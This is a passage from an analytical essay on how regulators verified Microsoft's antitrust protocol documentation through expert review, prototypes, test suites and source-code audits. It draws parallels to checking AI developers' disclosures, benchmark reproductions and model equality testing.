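Qualified people read Microsoft's documentation within a few months of each other and came to nearly opposite conclusions, perhaps partly because they were answering different questions. The professors compared the documents with what the industry normally produces for such a complex subject, while Barrett asked whether a programming team could use them for a real project. Documentation could be about as good as the industry average and still fail Barrett's test, although OTR thought Microsoft's was below average as well. The Commission's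 competition chief, Kroes (2006), in *Press conference on imposing penalty payments on Microsoft*, assured reporters that the Commission had considered the replies from Microsoft's experts very carefully. But more readers would only have added more opinions. A better way to settle the matter would have been to give the documents to programmers and see how far they got.

Microsoft did have some evidence of this sort. In *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006), Microsoft pointed out that more than a dozen companies were already shipping products based on similar documentation it had supplied in the United States. This is a stronger argument than the page count. It would be stronger still if those companies had built complete work group servers, because a product that uses only a few protocols can succeed even if most of the documentation is unusable.

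Microsoft's other main complaint was that nobody had told it clearly what to write. In a paper of March 2006, reproduced by the Danish edition of Computerworld, Microsoft accused the Commission of changing its requirements and refusing to put them in writing. After the fine in July, Microsoft claimed that it had received a clear definition only in April, had since met six of seven milestones on time, and had more than 300 employees working on the last. Kroes rejected the complaint. She called the 2004 decision "crystal clear" and thought Microsoft could have made the same effort two years earlier, before it faced fines.

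The two explanations are difficult to separate because the detailed schedule and the threat of a large fine arrived within months of each other. The 2004 decision defined the result Microsoft had to achieve, but a technical writer cannot tell from "complete and accurate" how much detail to include about a server's behaviour. The quick progress after April suggests that an agreed plan helped. This does not excuse the earlier documents, because a company that knows that its file-sharing protocol needs an explanation of message order can work out that its other protocols do too.

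### The offer of source code

In January 2006, Microsoft offered to let licensees read relevant parts of the Windows source code, which its general counsel, Brad Smith, called "the ultimate documentation". This seemed enough to settle the argument, because the code contains every behaviour of the server, including those Microsoft's writers forgot to document.

According to Network Computing's *Inside Windows*, Kroes replied that source code is normally no substitute for documentation, which is why programmers have to document it. The Commission thought code could at best complement the specifications. The code shows only how Microsoft's own server works. If it makes Windows wait thirty seconds before retrying a connection, a rival cannot tell whether PCs depend on that delay or a Microsoft programmer just picked a round number. The rival would also have to extract the rules from a huge program,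 and would risk copying Microsoft's code or having to prove later that it had not.

The code could have been more useful for checking the documents than for building a server. An examiner with both could pick a function in the code and look for its description in the documents, which would expose omissions that can't be found by reading the documents alone.

### From "unfit" to "substantially complete"

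The European Commission's *Commission imposes penalty payment of €280.5 million on Microsoft* (2006) reports that Microsoft's information was still incomplete and inaccurate on 20 June 2006, citing advice from Barrett and TAEUS. Microsoft submitted 8,500 pages in July. The Commission found the documentation still incomplete and, as Out-Law reported, asked for the rest by 23 November.

By then the method was changing. The Commission explained in March 2007 that Barrett was testing the November version (EUbusiness, *EU Microsoft Statement*, 2007). The Commission also repeated its earlier survey. IBM, Oracle and Sun inspected the documents again in December 2006, this time for four days, and Quest Software, another possible licensee, inspected them soon afterwards.

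In October 2007 the Commission accepted the documents, but said only that the interoperability information "appears to be substantially complete" (press release reproduced in SCL's *Microsoft v EU*, 2007). It expected that licensees might still raise problems, so Microsoft had to guarantee to them that the information was complete and accurate, and they could sue for damages in the High Court in London if it was not. The guarantee shifted the cost of a hidden omission to Microsoft, the only party that could have known about it. After nearly three years of examining the documents, the Commission evidently did not think that anyone could certify them as complete.

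### What a reader can and cannot see

Expert reading works well for finding faults that are visible on the page, such as an undefined term, two passages that contradict each other, or a call to an unexplained method. One clear example proves that the documents are incomplete, and a pattern of examples in a small sample suggests that the rest is no better.

Some errors leave no trace in the text, so an expert cannot find them by reading the documents alone. If a document gives the length of a password field as 16 bytes and the software uses 24, nothing in the sentence reveals the mistake. A reader also wouldn't notice that a protocol was missing if Microsoft had left out every reference to it. OTR's long list of defects therefore does not show how many mistakes of this kind the documents contained. A clean report from the same three-day review would have been much weaker evidence about the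 documents' quality than the damning one was.

Readers with outside knowledge can sometimes notice an omission that isn't apparent from the documents themselves. Oracle's expert knew that Microsoft was about to release a new version of Windows and expected it to use some new protocols. He became suspicious when he found none in the documents. Noticing such omissions depends on the firm's plans being public and on having readers who already know the field well, usually competitors or former insiders.

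### Reading what AI developers publish

Much of the outside scrutiny of AI developers also consists of experts reading documents. METR's criticisms of the survey in Anthropic's risk report, for example, required only careful reading.

Others score documents on a fixed scale. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether the company had disclosed a particular kind of information about how it builds its models, what they can do and how people use them. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models after release. The 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies, so the lower average does not necessarily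 mean that any given developer had become more secretive.

The index's researchers choose the questions in advance, which is an important improvement on OTR's method. A developer loses a point for each one it doesn't answer, so it cannot hide a gap behind a long report. But a false answer can earn the same point as a true one if nobody outside the company can check it, and a company loses no points for hiding a problem that none of the indicators covers. A high score also reveals little about whether the information is usable for a particular purpose. An evaluator studying cyberattacks may learn more from one detailed test report than from twenty disclosures about data licences.

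Developers of the most capable models who have signed the EU's Code of Practice must provide something closer to a specification. Before they put such a model on the market, they must send the EU's AI Office a model report that describes the model's design, capabilities and tendencies, how they expect people to use it, and how its versions differ. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. They must also document their tests and safeguards, include available reports from external evaluators, and update the report when the risks change materially.

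Several of these requirements would have helped with the faults in Microsoft's documents. The account of versions partly serves as a revision history. The conditions under which the safety argument fails are a kind of dependency, since a model may be safe only while a particular filter is running. Unlike the Commission's 2004 order, the Code also lists the topics that the document must cover, which makes later disputes about the meaning of "complete" less likely. It is still vague about how much detail is required, so one developer could describe a safeguard in a paragraph and another could describe the same safeguard in fifty pages.

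The Code also partly addresses the problem of selection. For each relevant test, the developer must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to show only favorable examples. If a developer reports that its model refused to help with an attack, the AI Office can read some of the refusals and see whether the model really refused or merely misunderstood the question.

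However, five samples will usually miss a rare failure. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, there is about a 95% chance that none of the five will show it. The developer also decides which tests to run and which count as relevant.

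## Building software from the documents

While the European Commission was collecting experts' opinions, the US Technical Committee had its engineers write small working programs from Microsoft's documents and log every obstacle they met. The committee was a body of software experts that monitored Microsoft under the US judgments, at Microsoft's expense. Its method found thousands of faults, but it was much worse at showing when the documents were finished, and people disagreed about how many of the faults mattered.

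### The prototypes

Ten Microsoft technical writers produced the first version, which ran to more than 5,000 pages and reached the Technical Committee on 6 August 2002. Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, report that the government at first worried about the price and terms of the licence, not the content of the documents. Doubts about the content grew after a complaint that the documents were incomplete. A 40-page standard for improving them existed by July 2004, and Microsoft released revised documents that December.

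The plaintiffs (the Department of Justice and the states) thought the new version was much better but were not confident that anyone could build software from it. They agreed on a one-year plan with Microsoft, described in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2005), one of a series with that title. The Committee would write a prototype for each task the licensing programme covered, such as checking a user's identity, and hire up to twenty more engineers to do it.

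The prototypes were not meant for sale or for licensees, so the engineers would finish each one only as far as they needed to judge the documents. A prototype login server could be slow and insecure, and could crash if a hundred people used it at once, as long as writing it showed whether the login instructions were right.

The engineers could use only Microsoft's documents and any outside sources that the documents specifically cited. This rule mattered because an experienced network programmer knows roughly how Windows behaves and may, without noticing, fill a gap in the instructions that would leave a newcomer stuck.

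Building software from the documents also exposes mistakes that reading them cannot, such as a wrong length for the password field, because a program that follows the faulty document will fail when it tries to communicate with a real PC.

### One fault from discovery to closure

The Committee called each logged fault a technical documentation issue, or TDI. A TDI was an error or ambiguity in Microsoft's explanation of how to make other software do what Windows did. As Page and Childers point out, it was not a defect in Windows, whose own login presumably worked.

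Suppose an engineer writing the login server wants it to handle an expired password. The server has to send the PC an error code, but she cannot find the code in the documents.

1. She checks the outside standards that the documents cite. If the code is not there either, she logs a TDI.
2. She gives it a priority. The US Department of Justice explained that a high-priority issue stopped the engineers from building the prototype. A medium-priority issue was a substantive problem that they could work around, although it might hold up a licensee. Lesser problems were low priority. The missing code is probably medium, since users with valid passwords can still log in.
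3. Microsoft receives the TDI with a deadline of seven, seventeen or thirty-two days, depending on its importance. Its staff look for the answer and propose a change to the text.
4. The Committee decides whether the change solves the problem. If it doesn't, the two sides keep discussing it.
5. Microsoft publishes the agreed text in its next release. Releases came monthly in 2006 and every six weeks by 2009.
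6. The Committee checks that the change is in the published document, and only then closes the TDI.

The last two steps could take a while. In the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* of April 2009, Microsoft described a TDI that the Committee opened in March and the two sides resolved in April. The Committee was unlikely to close it until after the next release on 27 May. An "open" TDI could therefore be a fault that nobody had looked at yet or one that everybody had agreed how to correct.

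The fourth step was the most revealing. In February 2006 the Committee selected 71 issues that were blocking its work and that its engineers could not readily solve themselves, and gave Microsoft 60 days for each. Microsoft proposed fixes for 58 of them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* of May 2006, only five of the 58 completely resolved the issue. Microsoft then assigned senior engineers to the work, and the success rate rose to about 35% for the next 17 fixes and about 66% for the 37 after that. Microsoft had also "closed" many less urgent issues, but the Committee checked a sample and found that slightly less than a third of the fixes had fully worked, so counting every reply as a solution would have hidden many remaining errors in the documents.

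The Committee also loosened its documents-only rule that February, after Microsoft offered licensees its source code. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* of February 2006, the engineers could now look for answers in the code and in public sources. When they found one, they sent Microsoft the question and the apparent answer, and Microsoft only had to confirm it and correct the text. This was faster and closer to a real licensee's position. But a working prototype now showed only that the documents and the code were sufficient together. Anyone judging the documents alone had to look at the list of questions the engineers had needed to ask.

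### The reset

By 1 February 2006 the Committee had submitted more than 1,000 issues, and more than 700 were still open. About 110 of the open issues were only waiting for a correction to be published. As recently as October, the plaintiffs had been pleased with the project and expected to finish it the following summer.

Microsoft gave the problem to Robert Muglia, the senior vice president who ran its server business. His team concluded that fixing the Committee's issues one at a time was unlikely to produce satisfactory documents in the foreseeable future. Microsoft would instead rewrite large parts of the documents, a plan the parties called the "reset". The parties would first agree on a schedule and a specification for the documents themselves, and the new text would then need testing.

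The specification came partly from Europe, where Microsoft had just agreed on one with the Commission's monitoring trustee. The Committee reviewed two of the first documents written to the new specification and found them far better than the old American ones. The new documents also resolved most of the critical issues that the engineers had logged against the old versions. This suggests that many of the TDIs came from the poor organization of the old documents, which Microsoft could have kept patching for years.

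The final plan had three templates for different kinds of protocol and five delivery milestones. Microsoft later added a sixth milestone for about thirty more protocols. Some of these were new, but according to Page and Childers, ten should have been in the original set. Microsoft had found overlooked protocols in the Windows source code. Building prototypes is a poor way to find such omissions, because an engineer cannot try to follow a document that does not exist. She may notice a missing protocol if her program fails without it, but not if it belongs to a feature she never tries to build.

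The original judgments were due to expire in November 2007. To allow time for the reset, the US Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2006) proposed to extend the protocol provisions to November 2009, and gave the plaintiffs the right to ask for up to three more years. It also required Microsoft to keep Muglia in charge of the rewrite. Microsoft agreed to credit licensees with all their royalties until the plaintiffs judged the documents "substantially complete".

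Microsoft delivered the last of the rewritten documents by early 2008, and the collection grew to more than 25,000 pages. But the Committee kept finding faults in the new text when testing it. More than 900 TDIs were open against the text when Judge Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other provisions in January 2008. The table combines figures from Page and Childers and the status reports. The counts of open TDIs are only roughly comparable, because the reports did not always include the same categories.

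| Date | Microsoft staff working on the documents | Open TDIs | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2002 | 10 | None logged yet | First 5,000 pages |
| Early 2006 | More than 210 (May) | More than 700 (February) | Reset |
| January 2008 | 630 | More than 900 | Rewrite delivered, testing continues |
| June 2008 | 750 | 1,276 | Testing continues |
| April 2009 | More than 600 | Rising | Switch to direct review |
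| December 2010 | Unclear | 6,018 | Last month for new TDIs |
| April 2011 | More than 400 | 837 | Closing remaining TDIs |

The staff numbers include people who spent only part of their time on the documents, and the later numbers include people who also worked on the European programme. Even so, Microsoft had evidently underestimated the job when it assigned ten writers to it.

### From building back to reading

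In early 2009 the Committee moved its engineers from building prototypes to reading the documents directly. Microsoft was about to release Windows 7, which came with many new and revised documents. It was also writing "system documents" to explain how several protocols work together. The Committee did not have time to build software from every page, so it kept prototypes only as a supplement.

It immediately began finding faults at a higher rate. The Committee's readers were in a much better position than the European experts, who could learn little about hidden errors by reading. The Committee's readers had years of experience with these documents, an agreed template to compare each one with, and months rather than three days. They could also cover more ground than engineers building software, since an engineer working on a login server may spend a week on an obstacle that a reader can log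 in ten minutes.

The two methods tend to find different faults. Someone reading the documents is more likely to notice that a template heading has nothing useful under it, while someone building software from them is more likely to notice that a number is wrong. So although reading found more TDIs per hour, it may not have found the faults most likely to stop a developer.

The plaintiffs expected thousands more. They explained in April 2009 that "substantially complete" meant only that the documents appeared, on an initial reading, to cover what the templates required in a reasonably thorough and comprehensible way. They wanted another eighteen months for a careful review, and Microsoft consented to an extension until 12 May 2011. The parties also agreed that an upcoming version of Windows would not justify another extension, since Microsoft is always working on one.

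The Committee was to stop filing TDIs on 1 January 2011 and spend the remaining months closing old ones. Closing them took longer than expected, as the US Department of Justice (2010) had noted in October. In December, the Committee filed far more new TDIs than anticipated. At the end of that month, 6,018 of its TDIs were active, many times the previous peak.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* of April 2011, the two sides resolved most of these TDIs within a few months. For one subject area, the Committee took over the documents and revised them itself, so the monitors wrote part of the disclosure they were there to check. Only 34 TDIs remained open in the other documents. The plaintiffs concluded that the documents were complete and good enough for the protocols to be "available for use by third parties", the wording of the original order. The Next Web's *Microsoft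 antitrust deal set to expire* (2011) reported that nobody objected to letting the judgments expire at a hearing on 27 April.

### What a fault count measures

The wind-down plan set a final target of 57 open TDIs, 5% of the number open on 30 April 2010, so about 1,140 must have been open in April. By December 2010 the total had risen more than fivefold, although Microsoft was correcting the documents throughout. The increase most likely came from engineers filing everything they could before a deadline, rather than from a sudden decline in the quality of the documents.

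A simple formula shows the problem:

new TDIs per month = pages examined × faults per page × share of faults that the examiners notice

Suppose engineers examine 2,000 pages a month, every ten pages contain one fault, and the engineers notice half of the faults. They will file 100 TDIs a month. If Microsoft then halves the number of faults and the Committee doubles the number of pages it examines, the engineers will still file 100, so the count will not show the improvement. If instead the documents stay the same and half the engineers leave, the count will drop to 50 and Microsoft will seem to be making progress.

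The number of open TDIs is even harder to interpret, because it also depends on how fast the two sides close them. At the end of February 2011 there were 2,899 outstanding TDIs from all sources, but 1,836 of them already had an agreed solution and were waiting for publication. The Committee filed no new TDIs from then until mid-April, so the total was almost certain to fall. One table Microsoft gave the court shows the backlog on the old documents dropping from 243 to 9 in a single period. By then the company was replacing those documents, and according to the same filing, more TDIs would inevitably emerge in the new ones.

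The plaintiffs understood this, and in May 2006 they told the judge that the number of open issues might rise during the rewrite even if Microsoft was making all the progress they could hope for. The US Department of Justice later proposed a better measure. If the text had improved, engineers building prototypes from the rewritten documents would find new TDIs at a much lower rate, and those TDIs would be less serious. This comparison is fair if the engineers do the same kind of work with about the same effort. The Committee's staff had grown from four to forty by August 2006, so the raw totals from different years aren't comparable. TDIs per hundred pages examined would have been more informative.

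None of this shows how many faults remain. One way to estimate that number is to have two teams examine the same pages independently. Suppose the first team finds 60 faults and the second finds 50, including 30 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults, which puts the total at around 100. Together the teams found 80, so about 20 remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones. Even a rough estimate like this would have given the judge more information than a chart of open TDIs.

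### How good is good enough?

Page and Childers accept that the documents had to be complete, accurate and usable. They object to how the plaintiffs measured this, and compare it with how a software company would develop a similar product. The company would find out what its customers want to do, write tests based on those tasks, and set a shipping date. It would fix the most important faults first and knowingly ship with others unfixed.

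In the protocol programme, the Committee's prototypes followed the documents Microsoft had written rather than projects that real developers had in mind. The judgments could be extended if the documents were not good enough, and the plaintiffs decided whether they were. Because Microsoft paid for everything, the plaintiffs had little reason to end the work.

Few companies seemed to want the protocols. The number of licensees grew from four in July 2003 to 47 in February 2008, but only 16 of the 47 were producing anything. Six had licences for a general server product, but none had made one. Microsoft had cut the price to almost nothing, and support was plentiful. Only two licensees came to an event where they could test their products with Microsoft's engineers. Page and Childers think most developers had alternatives, such as adding their own software to the PC or using public standards.

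They also point out that licensees had identified only 12 of the 1,276 TDIs outstanding in June 2008. (Their sentence could also mean that licensees had identified all 1,276, of which 12 were still open, but that is much less likely because licensees accounted for only 30 of the 837 outstanding in April 2011.) Microsoft had told the court that it knew of no licensee that had been unable to use a protocol because of flaws in the documents, and nobody contradicted it.

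In her January 2008 opinion, Judge Kollar-Kotelly did not think the number of licensees or products should decide whether Microsoft had complied. She regarded the provision as "aspirational", meant to keep open the possibility of a rival platform, and thought more developers might come once they had proper documents. She praised Microsoft's cooperation and did not find that it had wilfully and systematically violated the judgment. But she held it responsible for the delay, and noted that it had admitted to lacking the right resources and process before the reset.

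The number of licensees did not grow as she had hoped. It fell from 52 in April 2009 to 49 two years later, although the documents were far better by then. The number shipping products rose to 24. Licences also became a worse measure of interest after February 2008, when Microsoft put the documents on its website for free. By April 2011 people had downloaded them more than 574,000 times. But downloads are weak evidence that anyone built anything, so Page and Childers seem to have been largely right about demand.

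Their argument from the 12 TDIs is weaker. Licensees usually asked Microsoft a question and got an answer, and the question became a TDI only if someone at Microsoft filed one. The small number therefore partly reflects how Microsoft kept its records. It also leaves out any company that looked at the documents and gave up. Most of the Committee's TDIs were not trivial. Some were probably as minor as a spelling mistake, but in both February 2006 and April 2010, fewer than a fifth of the open ones were low priority. The Committee assigned those priorities itself, so this is not conclusive.

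Page and Childers propose Samba as a more realistic benchmark. Samba is a project that makes server software imitating Microsoft's, and its developers had learned the protocols by analysing the messages Windows machines exchange. It licensed the documents after Microsoft lost its European court case in 2007. Its developers would test the documents by using them, its customers around the world would report what didn't work, and Samba would certainly complain if Microsoft's explanations didn't help.

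Samba's developers were probably among the best-qualified people outside Microsoft to spot an error, so Samba is a good benchmark for the documents' accuracy in the areas it covers. They had no reason to test protocols that their product did not use. Unlike most licensees, they had also spent years working out how Windows behaves, and might not need an explanation that a newcomer would need. Samba is therefore a poor benchmark for whether an ordinary competent programmer can get started.

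The European standard was closer to what Page and Childers wanted, as they note. When the Commission accepted Microsoft's documents in October 2007, it asked only that they be good enough for a developer to base a software project on, provided that Microsoft kept fixing errors. This standard allows for some faults and gives the authority a point at which to stop. It is also vague, because documents that are good enough for a file server may not be good enough for a server that manages user accounts. The Technical Committee's prototypes in effect applied the European standard to one task at a time, though the American plaintiffs took much longer to decide that the documents were good enough.

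They did not insist on perfection either, and let the judgments expire with TDIs still open. They could do this because in 2009 they had agreed to a fixed end date, with a last day for reporting faults and a target for closing them. The end date was much like the shipping date that Page and Childers had recommended.

### Reproducing an AI developer's results

No outsider can build a frontier model from the developer's documents. The nearest equivalent is to repeat one of the developer's published evaluations, using the access the developer supplies, and see whether the result is the same.

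OpenAI's o3 model is still a good example, though its benchmark scores are now far out of date. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark created by the research group Epoch AI. No other model had reached 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the released model scored about 10% when Epoch ran the benchmark on it.

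The gap between the scores was too large to be chance. Epoch used 290 problems and thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180, and with that many problems, luck would normally move a score by only a few percentage points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or more computing time, or that the different set of problems mattered. The models also differed, as the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles and had tested the December version, reported. The December version had scored about 76% on its puzzles at the lower of two computing budgets, and the released version scored about 53% at a medium setting.

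OpenAI's original claim may well have been true, and the company had mentioned that the score came from a setting with a lot of computing time. But outsiders could not reproduce the score with what they had. In the terms of the Microsoft cases, the disclosure was perhaps accurate but not usable, and there was no parity, because OpenAI's staff had used a model and setup that nobody else had access to.

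The Technical Committee would have logged this as a TDI, or more likely as several. OpenAI would have had to say which version of the model it tested, how long the model could work on each problem, how many attempts it got, and what tools it had. The case would have stayed open until Epoch could run the test again and get a similar score. Instead, Epoch could only publish its own result and a list of possible reasons for the difference. The scoring rules can matter as much as these details. An outsider who repeated METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol but counted cheating differently could get a very different result.

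For dangerous capabilities, the direction of the mismatch matters. If a developer reports that its model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks and an evaluator gets 15%, the evaluator's access or methods are probably too weak, and she should not trust her other reassuring results. If the scores are reversed, the developer has probably underestimated the danger. A matching score is reassuring about that test, but an evaluator can only repeat the tests she knows about, just as the Committee's engineers could only build from the protocols that Microsoft had documented.

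## Checking the disclosure against the running system

Expert readers and prototype engineers both start from the documents, so neither is likely to notice a protocol that the documents never mention. Finding one requires starting from Windows and checking it against the documents. Microsoft and the Technical Committee recorded network traffic, ran tests against Windows and searched its source code. Each method revealed faults or omissions that earlier checks had missed.

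### Reading the traffic

Protocol messages travel between computers as long strings of numbers. A parser is a program that splits such a string into its parts and labels them, and each protocol needs its own parser. Page and Childers compare a parser to a transparent copy of a tax form that, when laid over a sheet of figures, shows what each figure represents.

In January 2005 Microsoft agreed to write parsers for nearly all the protocols it had to license, as an extension of Network Monitor, its free tool for recording network traffic. Microsoft's engineers would build each parser from the protocol documents, then run it on messages recorded from real Windows machines. If a document gave the password field 16 bytes but Windows used 24, the parser would mislabel everything after the password. The engineers would then correct the parser and the document.

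A full set of parsers could also expose an omission in the documents. Suppose the documents describe forty login messages, and Windows sends a forty-first when a password has expired. No parser fits that message, so it appears in the recording without labels, and an engineer can ask Microsoft what it is.

By June 2005 the plan had grown into a project code-named Troika, which would identify protocols in live traffic and check them against the documents automatically. Microsoft hoped to finish by the end of the year. But in November the US Department of Justice reported that the work had proved much more complex than expected, with tens of terabytes of test data alone. Microsoft scaled the project back, and the version of Network Monitor it declared complete in August 2006 apparently had no automatic checking. Judge Kollar-Kotelly later treated the failure as evidence that Microsoft had committed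 too few resources.

Even a working Troika could have checked only the messages that crossed the network during a recording. If an office uses a protocol once a year, a week's recording will probably miss it.

### Test suites

In late 2006 Microsoft began work on test suites, programs that send Windows the messages a document describes and check whether the replies match the document. These programs can trigger a message that a recording would capture only if it happened to be sent. According to Page and Childers, the suites resembled the Committee's prototypes but tested the documents against the Windows code.

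Here, a mismatch meant that the document was wrong, as with a TDI, whereas in ordinary software testing it would mean that the program had a bug.

*Model-Based Quality Assurance of Windows Protocol Documentation* (Grieskamp et al., 2008), written by Microsoft engineers, describes the model-based testing that the company used for some of the protocols. An engineer numbers each testable statement in a document, then turns the statements into a small model that lists the states the server can be in and what each message does in each state.

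Suppose the document states that five wrong passwords in a row lock an account, and that a correct one resets the count. The model needs six states, one for each count of wrong passwords from zero to four and one for a locked account. Software uses the model to generate sequences of logins, with the expected reply to each login. One sequence might be four wrong passwords, a correct one and another wrong one, after which the account should still be open. If Windows locks it, the documented rule is wrong.

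Six attempts, each right or wrong, make 64 possible sequences, and few engineers would write them all by hand. The software can use the model to choose a smaller set that still covers every change of state. Microsoft's team later estimated that this method took about 40% less effort than writing the tests by hand.

The testing still took a lot of work. Microsoft said 56 employees and contractors were working on the tests in February 2007. By June 2008, the US Department of Justice put the number at about 400, more than half of everyone working on the documents. Microsoft hired outside vendors to run the tests because they would use the documents more as a licensee would. It finished the ninth and last batch in March 2009.

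The tests seem to have found many faults in the rewritten documents. In July 2007 Microsoft logged 167 and the Committee logged 442, according to the US Department of Justice. In January 2008 Microsoft logged 251, including nine from licensees, and the Committee logged 57. These totals depend on how much each side was examining, but by then Microsoft was evidently finding many faults that the Committee had not reported.

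The obvious weakness was that Microsoft designed the tests and kept the records. In August 2007 it emerged that Microsoft had been delivering finished and unfinished test suites together, and that its earlier descriptions may have misled the Committee. Microsoft agreed to report only finished suites and gave the Committee access to its tool for tracking the unfinished ones.

The suites and the Committee's prototypes test different things. A suite can confirm that every statement about locked accounts is true without revealing that a newcomer could not build a login server from those statements. Page and Childers, however, thought the suites made the prototypes redundant, and found it curious that the Committee kept building them.

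The suites also covered only what the documents described. A test would expose an unexpected reply from Windows during a documented exchange, but nobody would write a test for a protocol that the documents left out entirely.

### The missing protocols

Microsoft had drawn up a list of protocols when the licensing programme began. Between September 2006 and February 2007, hundreds of its architects and engineers searched for protocols again. They found 21 beyond the 113 in the plan for the rewrite, though Microsoft soon corrected the count of additional protocols to 20. Ten of these were the protocols missing from the original set, and the other ten were new ones for a version of Windows Server still in development.

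Microsoft gave a preliminary account of the ten it had overlooked. Five concerned tasks that it rarely or never used, and three were extensions to public standards. One was needed only because a protocol covered by the order depended on it. Microsoft did not explain the tenth.

The account suggests that nobody had noticed them because rarely used protocols seldom turn up in recorded traffic, and because an extension to a standard is easy to mistake for the standard until somebody spots the extra field.

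In March 2007, the US Department of Justice said the plaintiffs were "particularly troubled" that Microsoft was still discovering protocols so late. The plaintiffs and Microsoft agreed that the Technical Committee would review the audit, and the Committee hired two consulting firms.

The first firm examined how Microsoft had conducted the audit, which Microsoft called Project Sydney. After the firm's report, Microsoft retrained more than 150 engineers, architects and project managers, along with 50 general managers, and had the people involved in the audit reassess their work. According to the US Department of Justice, this added 30 items to the audit's database. Microsoft concluded that three more protocols belonged in the disclosure, including an old one for administering a server remotely.

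It also found a protocol that it had never intended for use between a PC and a server, but that could run between them because of a coding error. Asking the engineers what they had designed would not have revealed this unintended use.

The second firm developed software to search the Windows source code. One way to search it is to find the functions that send or receive network data and trace back to the code that uses them. Any program that communicates must eventually call one of these functions. The firm found several protocols, or parts of protocols, that were missing from the audit database or from the documents it referred to. By February 2008 Microsoft had agreed to add six to both the database and the documents, and two more to the database alone. The two sides were still discussing a few others.

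Hundreds of Microsoft's own staff had already looked and missed these eight additions. Later in 2008, the Committee's testing found another protocol that was still missing from the database. While developing Windows 7, Microsoft learned that three sections of code it had believed to follow industry standards departed from them in a few respects.

The rewrite itself introduced some omissions. In August 2007 the Committee discovered that the new documents left out protocol elements that the old ones had included. Microsoft agreed to look for other deletions by hand, and it was supposed to consult the Committee before removing anything else. By June 2008 it had happened again. Some deletions may have been justified, for example if an element never left the server. But there was no record of changes between versions, and the US Department of Justice noted that even Microsoft had difficulty identifying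 what had been removed. An old disclosure is therefore worth keeping as a partial checklist for the new one.

A claim that a disclosure is incomplete can also be wrong. In a class action in Iowa, an expert claimed that Microsoft had failed to disclose some APIs covered by a separate part of the judgments. According to the US Department of Justice, the government plaintiffs and the Committee examined his material, met him, and found no evidence for the claim.

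### An inventory made from the system

Microsoft designed the Project Sydney database to capture every protocol that Windows used, including those it did not have to disclose. This made it much more useful for checking than a list of only the disclosed protocols, which would not show whether Microsoft had wrongly excluded one. Suppose Windows uses 200 protocols and Microsoft discloses 133. An outsider with the full database can go through the other 67 and ask why each falls outside the order.

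Microsoft's engineers had compiled the database, so it could repeat their oversights. The second firm could catch these because it made a separate list from the source code and compared it with the database. A disclosure's completeness can only be tested against an inventory made from the system itself. Ideally, that inventory comes from something the firm needs for its own purposes, as Microsoft needed the source code to run Windows.

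No single inventory will contain everything. A code search can miss a protocol that sends its messages in an unusual way, and recorded traffic leaves out whatever nobody used during the recording. If an item appears in only one of the two, an outsider at least has something specific to ask about.

Sometimes an outsider can find a second source without any access. Social Science One, a project based at Harvard, arranged for Facebook to give academics data on how its users saw and shared web links. Researchers had been working with a large version of the dataset since early 2020. In August 2021 Facebook separately published a report on the most widely viewed content in the United States. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the two and found that they did not match.

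Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook Sent Flawed Data to Misinformation Researchers* that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's US users, those whose activity gave no clear sign of their political leanings. Facebook blamed a technical error and apologized.

The omission could easily have distorted research on political news. Suppose the missing users account for half the views of a football story but only a fifth of the views of a political one. The data would then include 50% of the football story's views and 80% of the political story's, making the political story look 1.6 times as popular, relative to the football story, as it really was.

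Even careful analysis of the dataset might not have revealed this, because its numbers could all be correct for the users it covered. Facebook had also added random noise to protect privacy, which probably made odd totals look less suspicious. Giglietto's check worked because Facebook happened to publish a second set of figures, apparently without first comparing them with the data it had given researchers.

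### Is the tested model the deployed one?

An evaluator with black-box access cannot see which model produces the answers. The developer may have given her a different version from the one the public gets. It may also have quantized the public version, storing the model's numbers less precisely to cut running costs. Or it may send some customers' requests to a smaller model.

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Meta mentioned in the announcement that it had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. Users noticed that this version wrote longer answers, with many more emojis, than the Maverick they could download. The experimental version had ranked second on the site, while the released version ranked around thirtieth.

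Most differences are too small to notice by eye. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for them. The tester sends the same prompts many times to two endpoints (addresses at which a model answers requests) and checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from one model.

Their best test measures how closely pairs of answers match, character by character. If both endpoints run the same model, an answer from A should resemble an answer from B about as much as it resembles another answer from A. The test statistic is:

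D = average match within A + average match within B − 2 × average match between A and B

D should be close to zero if the models are the same. To judge whether D is suspiciously large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled answers give a D at least as large as the original.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or further training, about 77% of the time. The researchers then ran it on 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released. The usual 5% rate of false alarms would account for only one or two of these. The result shows that a model's name was a poor guide to what a customer would get, though it does not show that the providers were cheating, since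 a bug or an undisclosed cost-saving change could have the same effect.

### A comparison with numbers

A simpler version of the test shows how easily it can miss a small change. Suppose an evaluator picks a question that the model answers "yes" about half the time, and sends it 200 times each to her test endpoint and the public one. She gets 104 yeses (52%) from the test endpoint and 118 (59%) from the public one.

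For yes-or-no answers, D is twice the square of the difference between the two rates, here 2 × 0.07² = 0.0098. It is easier to work with the difference itself. Across both endpoints, 55.5% of the answers were yes, so the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.555 × 0.445 / 200) ≈ 0.05

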